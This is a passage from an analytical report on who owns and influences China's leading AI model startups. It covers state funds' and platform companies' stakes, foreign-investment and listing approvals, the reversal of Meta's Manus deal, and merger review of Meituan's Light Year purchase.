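Moonshot's best-known state shareholder is China Mobile, the country's largest mobile operator. It joined Moonshot's May 2026 funding round, according to China Money Network. All the investors in the round together bought a tenth of Moonshot, so China Mobile must have bought less than that, but how much it invested is not public.

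China Mobile also runs data centers and sells cloud services to businesses, so it has some of the same reasons to invest as Alibaba. It does not have a leading model of its own, so startups may be more comfortable partnering with it. Its investment in DeepSeek a few months later suggests that, like Alibaba, it did not want to depend on a single developer.

### DeepSeek's two rounds

State investors supplied 2% of the money in DeepSeek's first funding round and 27% in its second, iFeng reports, citing The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. The national AI industry fund was the only state investor in the first round. It paid about 980 million yuan for a 0.28% stake, according to 郑's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (2026).

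China Mobile and a company under Citic Securities each provided about 7.7% of the second round, Yicai Global reports, or roughly 8 billion yuan. China Telecom, China Life and the investment bank CICC also took part. The combined state holding can be estimated from the amount raised and the valuation:

second round: 27% × 105.5 billion yuan = 28.5 billion yuan

share bought: 28.5 ÷ 615.5 = 4.6%

first-round shares after dilution: 0.28% × (16.45 ÷ 19.9) = 0.2%

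State investors therefore own nearly 5% of DeepSeek, compared with about 4% for Tencent. The first figure depends on which companies The Information counted as state investors. Several of the other investors, such as the memory chip maker CXMT, also have state shareholders.

China Mobile and the other investors in the second-round partnership gave up their votes, as the commercial investors had in the first round, 郑 reports. The national fund, by contrast, bought its first shares directly from DeepSeek, and it probably did so again in the second round. DeepSeek's registered capital rose by about 3.47 million yuan in that round, but the partnership's 17.265% stake accounts for only 3.44 million. The remaining 32,000 yuan or so represents 0.16% of the company, worth about 1 billion yuan at the round's valuation, which is the amount the national fund reportedly invested in that round. If the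 fund bought those shares, it now owns about 0.4% of DeepSeek.

### State money and platform money compared

| Startup | State investors | Platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 14.9% for the six cities | 10.7% for Meituan, Ant, Tencent and Alibaba |
| DeepSeek | Nearly 5% | About 4% for Tencent, over 1% for JD.com and NetEase |
| MiniMax | Under 9.2% before listing | About 11.4% for Alibaba, 2.4% for Tencent |
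| Moonshot | Under 10% for China Mobile | Probably 20–26% for Alibaba, plus Tencent and Meituan |
| StepFun | No figure, but the main investors in one round | No figure for Tencent |

The percentages date from different months, and those for MiniMax and Moonshot are only upper limits on what state investors could have bought in a single round.

Ant owned 3.7% of Zhipu after the listing, and Tencent owned 1.6%. A company owned by four Alibaba executives held 1.5%, which is presumably Alibaba's own stake. Yicai's valuation suggests 3%, but it may have included Alibaba's indirect stake through Ant. Alibaba owns about a third of Ant, and adding a third of Ant's shares in Zhipu brings Alibaba's total to 2.8%.

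The platforms paid Zhipu about 1.15 billion yuan for new shares. The cities paid more than three times as much but own only about 1.4 times as many shares, because most of the platforms invested when Zhipu's valuation was lower. State money mattered to Zhipu mainly because it helped the company keep operating in 2025, after the platforms had stopped buying shares. Moonshot had no similar gap in platform funding because Alibaba kept investing. It took money from China Mobile only after its valuation had reached $20 billion.

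### What influence state shareholders have

A small state stake may help a startup by signaling official approval. A state-owned company might feel safer buying AI from a startup that its own city has backed. The Exchange Asia's *China’s AI Firm Zhipu Rises On Debut But Trails Hardware Peers* says local government funds helped Zhipu win contracts from state-owned companies.

Zhipu's revenue provides a rough test. Most of the city money came at the end of 2024 or later, so any effect on contracts should have appeared mainly in 2025:

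growth in 2024: 312 million yuan ÷ 125 million yuan = 2.5 times

growth in 2025: 724 million yuan ÷ 312 million yuan = 2.3 times

Zhipu's growth did not speed up after the cities invested. The cities may still have helped, because fast growth is harder to sustain as a company gets larger. But Zhipu was already selling to government bodies and large companies, and the cities may have chosen it for that reason.

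Shares can also give officials regular access to management. Until Zhipu listed, its investors, city funds and private investors alike, approved its annual budget. At the listing, the founders and the employee partnerships they control held about 30% of the votes, twice as many as the six cities combined. The cities have no reported agreement to vote together, and their interests differ; Tianjin and Chengdu, for example, might both want Zhipu's next office.

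The national fund's stake in DeepSeek is also useful mainly because it gives the fund access to the company. At 0.4%, the stake is too small to change the result of any vote. But under Chinese law, a direct shareholder in a company like DeepSeek can attend shareholders' meetings, read their minutes and ask to inspect the accounts. Investors in a partnership that owns shares in the company do not automatically have those rights. The fund may have valued this access more than its votes.

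Shares may matter little, though, if the state can get what it wants without them. A company needs regulators' approval to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public or to list abroad, and officials can also call its managers. In *Beyond Ownership* (2015), the legal scholars Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argued that ownership is a poor guide to state control in China because private companies also depend on the government's goodwill.

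China's national pension reserve was a shareholder in Ant when regulators stopped the company's stock market listing in November 2020, two days before trading was due to begin. The regulators did not need shares to stop the listing, and having a state shareholder did not protect Ant.

StepFun's decision to suspend its listing after the investigation of Shanghai's party secretary is harder to interpret. No public report links it to a shareholder vote. State money can bring political protection, but Shanghai's investments may have exposed StepFun to political risk by making it seem closer to the city's leaders than a startup with only private backers.

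Private investors seem to think the drawbacks of state money often outweigh its benefits. The economists Emanuele Colonnelli, Bo Li and Ernest Liu tested this in a field experiment with Chinese venture capital and private equity firms, which SCCEI summarizes in *Do China's Venture Capital and Private Equity Firms Welcome State Investment?*. Fund managers rated made-up profiles of potential investors, knowing their answers would help match them with real ones. The researchers randomly varied the profiles to isolate the effect of government ties.

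On average, the fund managers in the experiment disliked investors with government ties, and the best-performing firms disliked them most. Managers said they feared political interference by officials. They minded local government money less than provincial or central money. The experiment studied fund managers, not AI founders, who may have more to gain from government customers. Still, DeepSeek fits the pattern, because it could choose its investors and gave most state companies no votes. Zhipu had fewer alternatives by 2025 and apparently accepted local commitments.

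The evidence for political control through these shares is therefore weak. City funds seem to have gained local investment and large paper profits, and state companies gained closer ties to possible suppliers. The government's power over what the startups release and where they list comes mostly from regulation. But informal pressure rarely leaves a public record, so a state shareholder could have more influence than these examples suggest.

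### Golden shares

The state has bought tiny stakes with unusually strong rights, known as golden shares, in some internet companies. In the best-known case, a company partly backed by China's internet regulator bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in 2021, reportedly for only about 2 million yuan, and gained one of its three board seats. State investors have taken similar 1% stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and the social media company Weibo.

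Those companies distribute news and videos to huge audiences, and the government has long wanted to supervise that distribution closely. Chatbots also produce text for the public, so regulators could have a similar reason to want golden shares in AI startups. But no public report identifies a golden share in any of the six tigers or in DeepSeek.

The national fund's stake in DeepSeek looks somewhat like a golden share because it is tiny and carries votes, which most other outside shares do not. But the fund paid about the same price as Tencent, and there are no reports that it received a veto or a board seat. Hong Kong's ban on special rights after a listing covers Zhipu and MiniMax, but it would not necessarily prevent a state investor from buying a golden share in one of their subsidiaries. ByteDance, Weibo and Alibaba all sold their golden shares at the subsidiary level.

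## Government approval of foreign investors and overseas listings

Government bodies can influence who owns an AI startup without buying shares in it. In 2026 Chinese officials told startups to turn down American money, pressed them to move their parent companies to China and reversed a $2 billion sale to Meta. Some of these steps are public, while others are known only from press reports.

| Measure | Issued by | Date | How it is known |
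|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on overseas listings | China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) | 2023 | Published |
| Requests to drop offshore structures | CSRC | By March 2026 | The CSRC confirmed the practice, but individual requests are private |
| Instruction to refuse American money without approval | National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) and other agencies | By April 2026 | Press reports citing unnamed people |
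| Order to reverse Meta's purchase of Manus | NDRC's security review office | April 27, 2026 | Published without reasons |
| Regulation on outbound investment | State Council, China's cabinet | In force July 1, 2026 | Published |

### Approval to list abroad

Since 2023, Chinese companies listing outside the mainland, including in Hong Kong, have had to file with the CSRC, the national securities regulator. They cannot complete the listing until the CSRC clears the filing. The rule also covers red chips, the bankers' term for foreign-registered parents of Chinese businesses. Some red chips own those businesses outright, and others control them through VIE contracts. A mainland company can instead sell its own shares in Hong Kong, known as H shares.

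The 2023 rules still allow red chips. But in March 2026 the CSRC confirmed that it had asked some companies to give up their offshore structures before going further, according to *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026) by the law firm Withers. The CSRC cited concerns about regulatory risk and whether officials could see who owned the companies. Withers reports that only one red chip was cleared to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2026, compared with about 20 in a similar period of 2025.

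A lack of applicants does not explain the drop. About 27 of the 186 companies that applied to list in Hong Kong between January and March 18 were red chips, according to GMT8 Press (2026). Companies with VIEs had the most trouble, accounting for only 28 of the 470 filings (6%) under the CSRC's system by mid-April, according to Caixin's *China’s Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms’ IPO Paths* (2026). MiniMax had listed through a Cayman parent in January, just before this route narrowed.

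StepFun had another reason to give up its offshore structure. Caixin reports that state shareholders need approval to invest abroad, which makes it awkward for them to own part of a Cayman company. A startup that takes money from city funds may therefore find it easier to keep its parent company in China.

### Approval of foreign investors

A government "negative list" restricts foreign ownership of mainland companies by industry. It caps foreign holdings at 50% in many value-added telecom services, a category that includes many online businesses. The government has lifted the cap for some of these services in pilot areas in Beijing, Shanghai, Hainan and Shenzhen, according to a draft Hong Kong listing document from 2026. It is not always clear which category an AI model or chatbot belongs to.

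The other limit is a national security review. The NDRC, the state planning agency, runs it with the Commerce Ministry under measures that took effect in January 2021. In sensitive fields such as important information technology, foreign investors are supposed to file before buying more than half of a company or gaining significant influence over it. A minority stake can therefore require a review if it gives the investor influence over staff, finances or technology. A full review can take about seven months, according to Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026).

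Many foreign investors did not file. Withers explains that the measures set no specific penalty for skipping the review and that the worst outcome was an order to undo the investment. No one had publicly received such an order until 2026.

In April 2026 the NDRC and other agencies also privately told several companies, including Moonshot and StepFun, to refuse American money unless the government approved it, according to Bloomberg's *China to curb US investment in tech companies after Meta deal*. Regulators planned a similar restriction on sales of existing ByteDance shares to American investors. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and neither the agencies nor the companies commented. It is unclear whether the instruction covers a Chinese fund that raises some of its money from Americans.

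The State Council's regulation on outbound investment lets officials review overseas investments and transfers of assets that may affect national security, order investors to sell their shares, and impose fines, The Jerusalem Post reports. It does not list the kinds of deals that would fail a review. The State Council signed it on May 5 and published it on June 1, after Moonshot had decided to move its parent company to China, so the published regulation did not cause that decision. It could affect later founders who want to move a startup's technology abroad.

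### How Moonshot moved its parent company

The Wall Street Journal reported in late March 2026 that Moonshot was considering replacing its Cayman parent with a company in China or Hong Kong. According to The Decoder, Moonshot was discussing the restructuring with lawyers while raising money at a valuation of $18 billion. The Next Web's *$20bn Kimi developer Moonshot abandons VIE structure for HK listing* reports that the company first hoped to keep its structure, but officials made it clear that an exemption was unlikely.

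In mid-May, Moonshot told shareholders by email that it would begin dismantling its offshore structure. It planned to turn its Chinese business into a joint venture, a company with both Chinese and foreign shareholders. Foreign investors could then keep their stakes, according to KrASIA's *Moonshot AI plans IPO revamp*.

The investors had to exchange their shares because they owned almost nothing in China. In April, Yang Zhilin was the registered owner of about 79% of Moonshot's main Chinese company, but Alibaba, Tencent and others had invested more than $2.2 billion in the Cayman parent. The VIE contracts passed the Chinese company's profits to the parent, so Yang's 79% was a poor guide to his real share of the business.

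A move like this usually involves several steps:

1. The shareholders agree on what percentage of the Chinese company each will receive.
2. They take up those shares, directly or through affiliates.
3. The parent cancels their old shares, and the companies end the VIE contracts.
4. The Chinese company becomes a joint stock company, which can sell shares to the public.

The investors also have to renegotiate their redemption rights and other special terms, and employees' stock options need replacing. Caixin estimated that the whole process would take six to 12 months.

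The rise in Moonshot's registered capital in China, from 2.24 million to 11.58 million yuan, gives a rough idea of how ownership changed. If the old registered owners took none of the new capital, their shares would have fallen as follows:

all old owners together: 2.24 ÷ 11.58 = 19%

Yang: 79% × 19% = 15%

Yang may have ended up with more, because he could have exchanged his own Cayman shares for some of the new capital. Either way, most of the Chinese company now probably belongs to people and funds that were not on its register in April.

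Moonshot filed its listing application in September, before the move was complete. The two processes could overlap because the application only started a review.

### What happened to Alibaba's and Tencent's shares

Alibaba and Tencent are Cayman Islands companies, so they would be foreign investors if they held shares in the new Moonshot directly. They could also hold the shares through Chinese affiliates, as Alibaba appears to do with Zhipu and Tencent does with DeepSeek. Neither company has disclosed how it has held its Moonshot shares since the move.

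Whether the platforms hold their shares directly or through Chinese affiliates could affect how much other foreign investors can own. If the 50% cap applies to Moonshot and Alibaba holds 20–26% directly, Alibaba would use up about half of the allowance, and Tencent, Meituan and the venture funds that invest in dollars would have to share the rest. Using affiliates would avoid this problem if regulators accepted them as domestic.

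In practice, officials seem to treat Alibaba as a Chinese company. It is listed in both New York and Hong Kong and has many American shareholders, yet it invested in Moonshot's July round three months after the reported instruction on American money. No public report mentions a security review of its stake.

The move should not have changed the platforms' economic share of Moonshot if everyone exchanged shares in proportion. Because of the move, however, Moonshot's early investors will be banned from selling their shares for one year after a listing, as Zhipu's are. That ban does not apply to companies with a Cayman parent, such as MiniMax.

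### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus is an AI agent that can carry out tasks such as analyzing stocks. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, had Chinese founders and staff in China when it launched the product in March 2025. That spring the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment at a valuation of about $500 million. The US Treasury then began examining whether the investment broke US rules.

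In July, Manus moved its China-based staff to Singapore and cut dozens of jobs. It also blocked Chinese users from its website. By December, when Meta announced that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion, the company was formally Singaporean. Meta promised that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would close its remaining operations in China.

China's Commerce Ministry said in January 2026 that it would examine Meta's purchase of Manus, and by March the authorities had reportedly barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China. On April 27 the NDRC announced that its security review office had prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to cancel it, according to Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) notes that the purchase had closed four months earlier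 and that Meta had already integrated Manus into its operations.

Officials gave no reasons in the announcement, and lawyers disagree about the legal basis. Withers thinks Manus's technology probably fell under an existing export restriction on personalized recommendation systems. Morgan Lewis argues that the export list did not clearly cover AI agents, and that officials used the security review because its terms were broader and it allowed them to reverse a completed deal. Morgan Lewis's explanation fits better, since the security review office issued the order. The firms agree that officials cared more about where the technology was developed than about where the company was registered.

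China had several ways to make the parties comply even though both companies were abroad. Morgan Lewis points to founders' family ties in China and to a buyer's business with Chinese customers and suppliers. Meta sells billions of dollars of advertising a year to Chinese companies. China would find it harder to stop a sale if the founder had no ties to China and the buyer had no business there.

Meta separated its operations from Manus in June. In August, Tencent and the venture capital firms ZhenFund and HongShan bought the company back for $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026). The separation also required deleting some data that users had created since the sale. TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reports that Manus was independent again under its original founders by early September.

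Benchmark, previously the largest shareholder, did not join the buyback. Tencent took over its stake and became the largest shareholder. Benchmark had invested at a quarter of the price Meta paid, so it may have made a large profit if it kept the proceeds. The order was meant to keep technology from coming under American control, and it also left Tencent with a larger stake in a well-known AI company.

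Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, said the decision was not a ban on AI companies going abroad. Companies can still sell to foreign customers, as Moonshot and MiniMax do. But a founder who sells the whole company to an American buyer now risks having officials reverse the sale after it closes.

### American limits on investment

The American outbound investment rules of January 2025 apply to AI, advanced chips and quantum computing. Americans may not invest in a Chinese company that develops an AI model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. They must report many investments in companies whose models used more than 10²³ operations. Stricter rules apply to military and surveillance uses. Investors cannot ask the Treasury to approve a deal in advance, and deliberate violations can lead to criminal penalties.

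The rules exempt shares that already trade on a stock exchange. An American fund may therefore be unable to join a Chinese startup's private funding round but free to buy the startup's shares once they are listed.

For startups such as Manus, moving abroad may satisfy neither the American nor the Chinese government. American investment limits encourage Chinese startups to move so that American funds can invest in them, but cutting ties with China can lead Chinese officials to intervene. Morgan Lewis adds that if China can still reverse a relocated company's sale, American regulators have more reason to consider the company Chinese.

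### More room for Chinese investors

Domestic investors had plenty of money for the best-known startups in 2026. Chinese companies were the best-known backers of Moonshot's May round, which came soon after the reported instruction to refuse American capital. The largest outside investors in DeepSeek's first round were also Chinese. Fortune (2026) reports that the state got better terms in that round than the commercial investors, because its national AI fund was free to sell its shares.

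The Chinese government was also making it easier to list at home. In June, CSRC chairman Wu Qing said that the regulator would open the STAR Market's fifth listing standard to AI companies, according to Global Times' *China's top securities regulator to expand support for IPOs in AI field* (2026). That standard allows companies to list before they make a profit. Listing this way gives startups another way to raise money without an offshore parent or foreign investors, although approval is not guaranteed.

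It is hard to measure how much the 2026 restrictions added to the platforms' influence, because American venture money was already shrinking and Alibaba and Tencent had bought most of their stakes before the restrictions. Moonshot's valuation also more than doubled between May and October, so losing American investors did not leave it short of buyers. Less successful startups may find American investors harder to replace.

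Foreign investors can still own shares in Chinese AI startups. Moonshot's existing foreign investors can stay through the joint venture, and investors from around the world can buy shares in Hong Kong. The restrictions have a clearer effect on sales of whole companies. American buyers are largely excluded, so a founder who wants to sell will usually have to look to Chinese companies. The platforms are among the few that could pay billions of dollars, though their purchases would be subject to competition review.

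## Meituan's purchase of Light Year and Chinese merger review

In June 2023 Meituan bought all of Light Year, a startup that planned to train large language models. No other platform has fully acquired one of the early Chinese model startups. Light Year's founder had fallen ill, and Meituan paid roughly as much as the company held in cash. The purchase did not require approval under Chinese merger law because Light Year had almost no revenue. Most of the platforms' investments in model startups probably did not require review either, for the same reason or because they did not give the investor control.

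### Wang Huiwen's startup

Wang Huiwen co-founded Meituan with Wang Xing, its chief executive, and gave up his executive job there in 2020. In February 2023 he said he had invested $50 million to start an AI company, according to *China’s Meituan Buys Co-Founder’s AI Startup for USD285 Million* (Lu and Lv, 2023). Wang Xing said in March that he would invest his own money in the company and join its board, an article on NetEase reports.

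Light Year raised most of its money in May. The venture capital firm HongShan paid $28 million for 2.44% of the Cayman parent, valuing it at about $1.15 billion. The company was then three months old and had no product.

Light Year had also bought into OneFlow, a small Beijing company that developed software for training AI models. It owned only 46.5% of OneFlow. The founder, Yuan Jinhui, and a partnership he mostly owned held the rest. OneFlow lost 19 million yuan in 2022.

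In late June Wang Huiwen resigned from Meituan's board because of his health. Shareholders were due to vote on his re-election on June 30, but Meituan withdrew the resolution (Meituan, 2023). Four days after he resigned, Meituan announced that it was buying Light Year, which had about 70 employees, according to TechNode (2023).

### What Meituan paid

The terms appear in Meituan's *Connected Transactions in Relation to the Acquisition of the Entire Interest* (2023), a notice to the Hong Kong stock exchange. Meituan paid cash for the shares in Light Year's Cayman parent. It also paid Wang Huiwen one yuan for Light Year's Chinese company and took on that company's convertible bonds.

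cash for the shares: $233.7 million

bonds: 366.9 million yuan, or about $50.5 million

total: about $284 million

Light Year had net cash of $285 million, and Meituan said it had set the price with reference to that figure. It therefore paid nothing extra for the technology or the team. If the net cash figure already subtracts the money owed to bondholders, as the term usually implies, Meituan received about $51 million more than it paid for the shares, close to the amount Wang Huiwen said he had invested at the start.

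| Seller | Share of the Cayman parent | Payment from Meituan |
|---|---|---|
| Wang Huiwen | 76.72% | Nothing |
| HongShan | 2.44% | $28 million |
| Wang Xing | 0.43% | $5 million |
| Other investors | 20.41% | $200.7 million |

HongShan and Wang Xing got back exactly what they had paid in May. Wang Huiwen gave up shares worth about $880 million at the price HongShan had paid, though he could hardly have sold them for that once he was too ill to run the company.

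Meituan had to disclose these terms because three of the sellers were connected persons under Hong Kong's rules. Wang Huiwen had just left Meituan's board, Wang Xing was its chairman, and Neil Shen, who controls HongShan, was also a director. Wang Xing and Shen did not vote when the board approved the purchase. The deal was too small relative to Meituan to need a shareholder vote.

Li (2023), in *Meituan Settles Biggest AIGC Deal in China*, calls the purchase a bailout. That description fits the staff better than the investors, who could probably have recovered much of their money by closing Light Year, because the company still had most of what it had raised.

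### The team and Meituan's own models

Yuan left Meituan within months of the acquisition and founded SiliconFlow, which sells access to AI models. Alibaba's cloud business later led a funding round for SiliconFlow. A takeover is less attractive when a startup's main asset is its team, because the researchers can leave after the buyer acquires the shares.

Meituan released its first large open-weight model, the 560-billion-parameter LongCat-Flash, in September 2025. In *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, Osawa compares this to DoorDash, the American food delivery company, building its own language model from scratch. No public account establishes how much LongCat draws on Light Year's work. The model came out more than two years after the purchase, and the field had changed a great deal in that time.

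After Light Year, Meituan bought minority stakes in Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek, and did not try to repeat the takeover.

### Which deals need approval

The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) reviews mergers in China. Companies must notify it of a deal that gives someone control of a business if the companies involved have enough turnover, which is roughly their sales revenue after sales taxes. They may not complete the deal until SAMR approves it.

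The government raised the turnover thresholds in January 2024, for the first time in about 16 years. The law firm Han Kun, in *经营者集中申报标准迎来调整* (2024), lists the old and new figures:

| Turnover in the previous financial year | Before January 2024 | Since January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All companies involved, worldwide | Over 10 billion yuan | Over 12 billion yuan |
| All companies involved, in China | Over 2 billion yuan | Over 4 billion yuan |
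| Each of at least two companies, in China | Over 400 million yuan | Over 800 million yuan |

A deal has to meet the third threshold and at least one of the first two. A large platform easily meets the first two on its own, so when it buys a whole startup, the outcome depends on whether the startup meets the third.

None of the tigers with published revenue for 2025 would have passed. Zhipu had revenue of 724 million yuan and StepFun just under 500 million. MiniMax had 543 million but earned over 70% of it abroad, and SAMR counts only sales to buyers in China:

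543 million yuan × 30% = 163 million yuan

Under the old threshold of 400 million yuan, a platform buying Zhipu in 2026 would probably have had to notify SAMR, and one buying StepFun may have had to as well. The 2024 change therefore exempted some takeovers of model startups from compulsory review, although its stated aims were to lower costs and encourage investment generally.

Officials had considered a rule for large companies that buy small but valuable ones. Economists call such deals "killer acquisitions" when the buyer aims to eliminate a future competitor. A June 2022 draft included a test based partly on the target's market value, according to Baker McKenzie's *China*. Han Kun notes that it would have applied to buyers with revenue above 100 billion yuan, which include Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan. The final version left out the test.

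SAMR can still call in a smaller deal if it has evidence that the deal restricts or may restrict competition. According to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a guide by the law firm King & Wood, SAMR has no time limit for doing so. If the deal has already closed, the companies have 120 days to submit a notification after SAMR asks for one.

The legal scholars Li Guohai and Wang Xiao (2023), in *论反垄断法对未达申报标准的经营者集中之规制*, argue that the law does not make clear enough what evidence justifies a call-in. SAMR's guidelines for internet platforms, from February 2021, offer some help. They recommend close attention to small deals in four situations:

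- one of the companies is a startup or a new platform
- a company has low turnover because its services are free or cheap
- the market is highly concentrated
- there are few competitors

The first two describe most Chinese chatbot developers well, but the other two fit less well because at least ten companies in China train large models.

### The control test

An investor can control a company without owning most of it. SAMR's *经营者集中申报规范* (2025), the official standard for merger notifications, distinguishes sole control from joint control, which two or more investors share. It also recognizes control in practice, where, for example, the largest shareholder may be able to win most votes with well under half of the shares because the other shareholders are scattered and often miss meetings.

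SAMR considers how shareholders and directors vote, who appoints senior managers, why the investor is buying the shares, and whether the investor and the company have an important business relationship. Chambers adds that a minority stake can count if it comes with the right to appoint directors, vetoes over major business decisions, or control of key resources.

A platform that supplies most of a startup's computing could meet that last description. Alibaba provides a considerable part of the computing behind Moonshot's Kimi, and SAMR might consider this when deciding whether Alibaba shares control of Moonshot. No known decision treats a cloud contract this way.

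Competition lawyers usually regard an investor as having joint control if it can veto the annual budget, the business plan or the choice of chief executive, because such a veto gives it a say in how the company competes. A veto over closing the company or changing its constitution is usually not enough, since it mainly protects the value of the investor's shares.

A minority stake can qualify for merger review if it gives the buyer shared control. In October 2025, a company in the Sunny Optical group agreed to take about 30% of Goertek Optical, which also makes optical parts. The Goertek group kept just over 50%, but the merger notice describes the two as sharing control. The notice does not list their rights, but the shared control probably comes from vetoes.

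Company law and competition law can therefore differ on who controls a business. Wu Peicheng and Tong Yujie (2024), in *反垄断法与公司法视阈下公司“控制权”认定的冲突与调和*, find that Chinese companies mostly rely on the company law meaning of control, and warn that a company can break the merger rules by doing so without realizing it.

### Light Year and a 36% stake

Meituan gained sole control of Light Year, so the purchase met the first condition for review. It did not meet the turnover condition, for which the old threshold of 400 million yuan still applied in June 2023. Light Year had no operations before 2023, and OneFlow had total assets of about 16 million yuan.

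The SAMR filing mentioned in Meituan's notice was for a change of shareholder in the company register, which SAMR also runs. The notice does not list merger approval among the deal's specific conditions. SAMR could have ordered a merger review of the purchase, but nobody has reported that it did.

Alibaba's stake of about 36% in Moonshot in early 2024 is harder to classify because the vetoes that came with it are not public. The table applies SAMR's rules to four possible versions of the stake, assuming that Yang Zhilin controlled Moonshot before Alibaba invested.

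| Rights attached to the 36% stake | Does Alibaba have control? | Must the companies notify SAMR? |
|---|---|---|
| No vetoes, and Yang keeps most of the votes | No | No |
| No vetoes, but Alibaba can usually win votes because the other holders are scattered | Possibly, in practice | No, because Moonshot's turnover is too low |
| Vetoes over the budget or senior managers | Yes, jointly with Yang | No, because only Alibaba has enough turnover |
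| The same vetoes, with a second large company holding them too | Yes, jointly with Yang and the other company | Yes |

The last row follows from SAMR's practice of counting every company that shares control after a deal as one of the companies involved. If Alibaba and Tencent both had vetoes over Moonshot's budget, SAMR would count them both. Each has far more than 800 million yuan of turnover in China, so the deal that gave them those vetoes would need approval even if Moonshot had no revenue.

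This gives platforms that invest in the same startup a reason to avoid strong vetoes. Alibaba and Tencent have both invested in four of the tigers, so the issue could have come up repeatedly. Whether it influenced their contracts is unknown.

If each share carries one vote, a 36% stake is also usually enough to block major changes to a company without any special contract. These vetoes are mostly protective and would not normally count as control.

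### Enforcement since 2020

For years the internet companies rarely notified the authorities of their acquisitions. Many of the companies used variable interest entities (VIEs), whose legality was uncertain, and the authorities were reluctant to review deals involving them. Companies took this to mean they could go ahead without approval.

That changed in December 2020, when SAMR fined Alibaba, Tencent's online book company China Literature, and the parcel locker company Hive Box 500,000 yuan each for deals they had not reported. Alibaba's case concerned Intime, a department store chain whose shares it began buying in 2014. SAMR fined Alibaba even though it found that the purchase had not harmed competition. Two months later, the platform guidelines stated explicitly that the merger rules cover VIEs.

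The fines were tiny for companies of this size, but SAMR soon imposed many of them, announcing penalties in 43 cases in November 2021 alone. It also punished the platforms for how they treated merchants. Pekingnology's *Beijing's anti-monopoly findings on Alibaba* describes the record $2.8 billion fine that Alibaba received in April 2021 for abusing its dominance by pressing merchants not to sell on rival sites. In October, SAMR fined Meituan 3.4 billion yuan for similar demands on restaurants.

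Tencent suffered the most important defeat in merger review in July 2021, when SAMR blocked its plan to merge Huya and Douyu, the two largest Chinese video game streaming sites, which together had more than 70% of the market by revenue. Tencent already controlled Huya, and SAMR found that Tencent shared control of Douyu with the founders, although it owned only a little more than a third of Douyu's shares. Alibaba's stake in Moonshot was about the same size in 2024, so SAMR could plausibly have found that Alibaba shared control of Moonshot if it had similar rights there.

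The same month, SAMR ordered Tencent to give up exclusive music rights because of an unreported acquisition from 2016. According to Chambers, this is still the only unreported deal in which SAMR imposed such conditions. SAMR also fined Tencent 500,000 yuan, the maximum at the time, which Chambers misstates as 50,000.

An amended law raised the penalties for unreported deals in August 2022. The maximum fine is now 5 million yuan if the deal does not restrict competition and 10% of the company's annual revenue if it does. SAMR can also order the buyer to sell the shares. The fines that SAMR published between the start of 2025 and mid-May 2026 ranged from 800,000 to 2 million yuan.

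The campaign against the platforms was ending by the time Meituan bought Light Year. Many observers saw the fine of nearly $1 billion on Ant Group in July 2023 as the campaign's last major act. In August 2024 SAMR said Alibaba had stopped the practices that led to its 2021 fine, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Wins Beijing’s Approval, Ending Years-Long Scrutiny* (2024). Most of the platforms' first investments in the tigers therefore came after the worst of the pressure, though managers still remembered it well.

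Enforcement against platforms increased again in 2026. SAMR fined the travel company Trip.com 5.2 billion yuan ($776 million) for monopolistic conduct in hotel booking. China Money Network's *China Launches Antitrust Probe on Alibaba and Meituan Units* (2026) reports that SAMR's Beijing branch was investigating Alibaba's and Meituan's travel businesses in September. These cases concern how the companies treat hotels and competitors, not what they buy. Meanwhile, Alibaba was planning to lead a $300 million investment in UniPat AI, which makes tests and training environments for AI models, and Tencent was expected to take part. The investigation evidently did not make either company give up minority stakes.

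### Has SAMR reviewed a stake in a model startup?

By early December 2026, no SAMR review of a platform's investment in a Chinese AI model startup had become public. None of the prohibitions or conditional approvals in lawyers' surveys of 2025 and 2026 involves such an investment.

SAMR also publishes unconditional approvals. In November 2026, for example, it disclosed its approval of ByteDance's sale of the game studio Moonton to a Saudi company, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s sale of Moonton to Saudi Arabia’s Savvy clears Chinese antitrust review* (2026). A full review of Alibaba's investment in Moonshot would therefore normally leave a public record. But SAMR approves hundreds of deals a year and the press reports only a few, so a routine approval could have gone unnoticed. Companies can also consult SAMR privately before deciding whether to file.

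SAMR has become more willing to call in small deals in other industries. Slaughter and May's *A Look Back at the Year of the Snake* (2026) names five, including deals in chip design software, cybersecurity and medicine supply. Chambers counts two, perhaps because it uses a narrower definition. One of the five, Qualcomm's purchase of the chip company Autotalks, led to an investigation rather than an ordinary review.

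SAMR prohibited two of the five deals. It intervened in one, between the pharmaceutical companies Yongtong and Huatai, almost six years after the deal had closed and made the companies undo it. A platform that takes over a model startup today might therefore have to give it up later, even if the startup is too small for compulsory review.

Large platforms can still get approval for takeovers. Tencent's music company announced in June 2025 that it would buy all of Ximalaya, a leading podcast and audiobook service. SAMR approved the purchase in May 2026 with five conditions, including a ban on exclusive licensing, according to Asia IP's *China conditionally approves online-audio merger, bans exclusive licensing* (2026). That wait of about 11 months would be a serious problem for a model developer. In a slightly shorter period, from December 2025 to October 2026, Moonshot released several new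 models and its valuation rose more than tenfold.

### Why the platforms bought minority stakes

Light Year's founder was willing to sell, the company held enough cash to cover its purchase price, and its revenue was too low to require merger review. Other startups usually lacked at least one of these advantages. The main explanations for why the platforms preferred minority stakes are therefore that they feared review, founders refused to sell, and buying whole companies was too expensive.

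The law gives only limited support to fear of review as an explanation, although the explanation sounds convincing after the events of 2021. A platform could have bought any of the tigers in 2023 or 2024 without notifying SAMR, because the startups' revenue was too low to require it. Even Zhipu took in only 125 million yuan in 2023. A minority stake also doesn't avoid review if it comes with strong vetoes.

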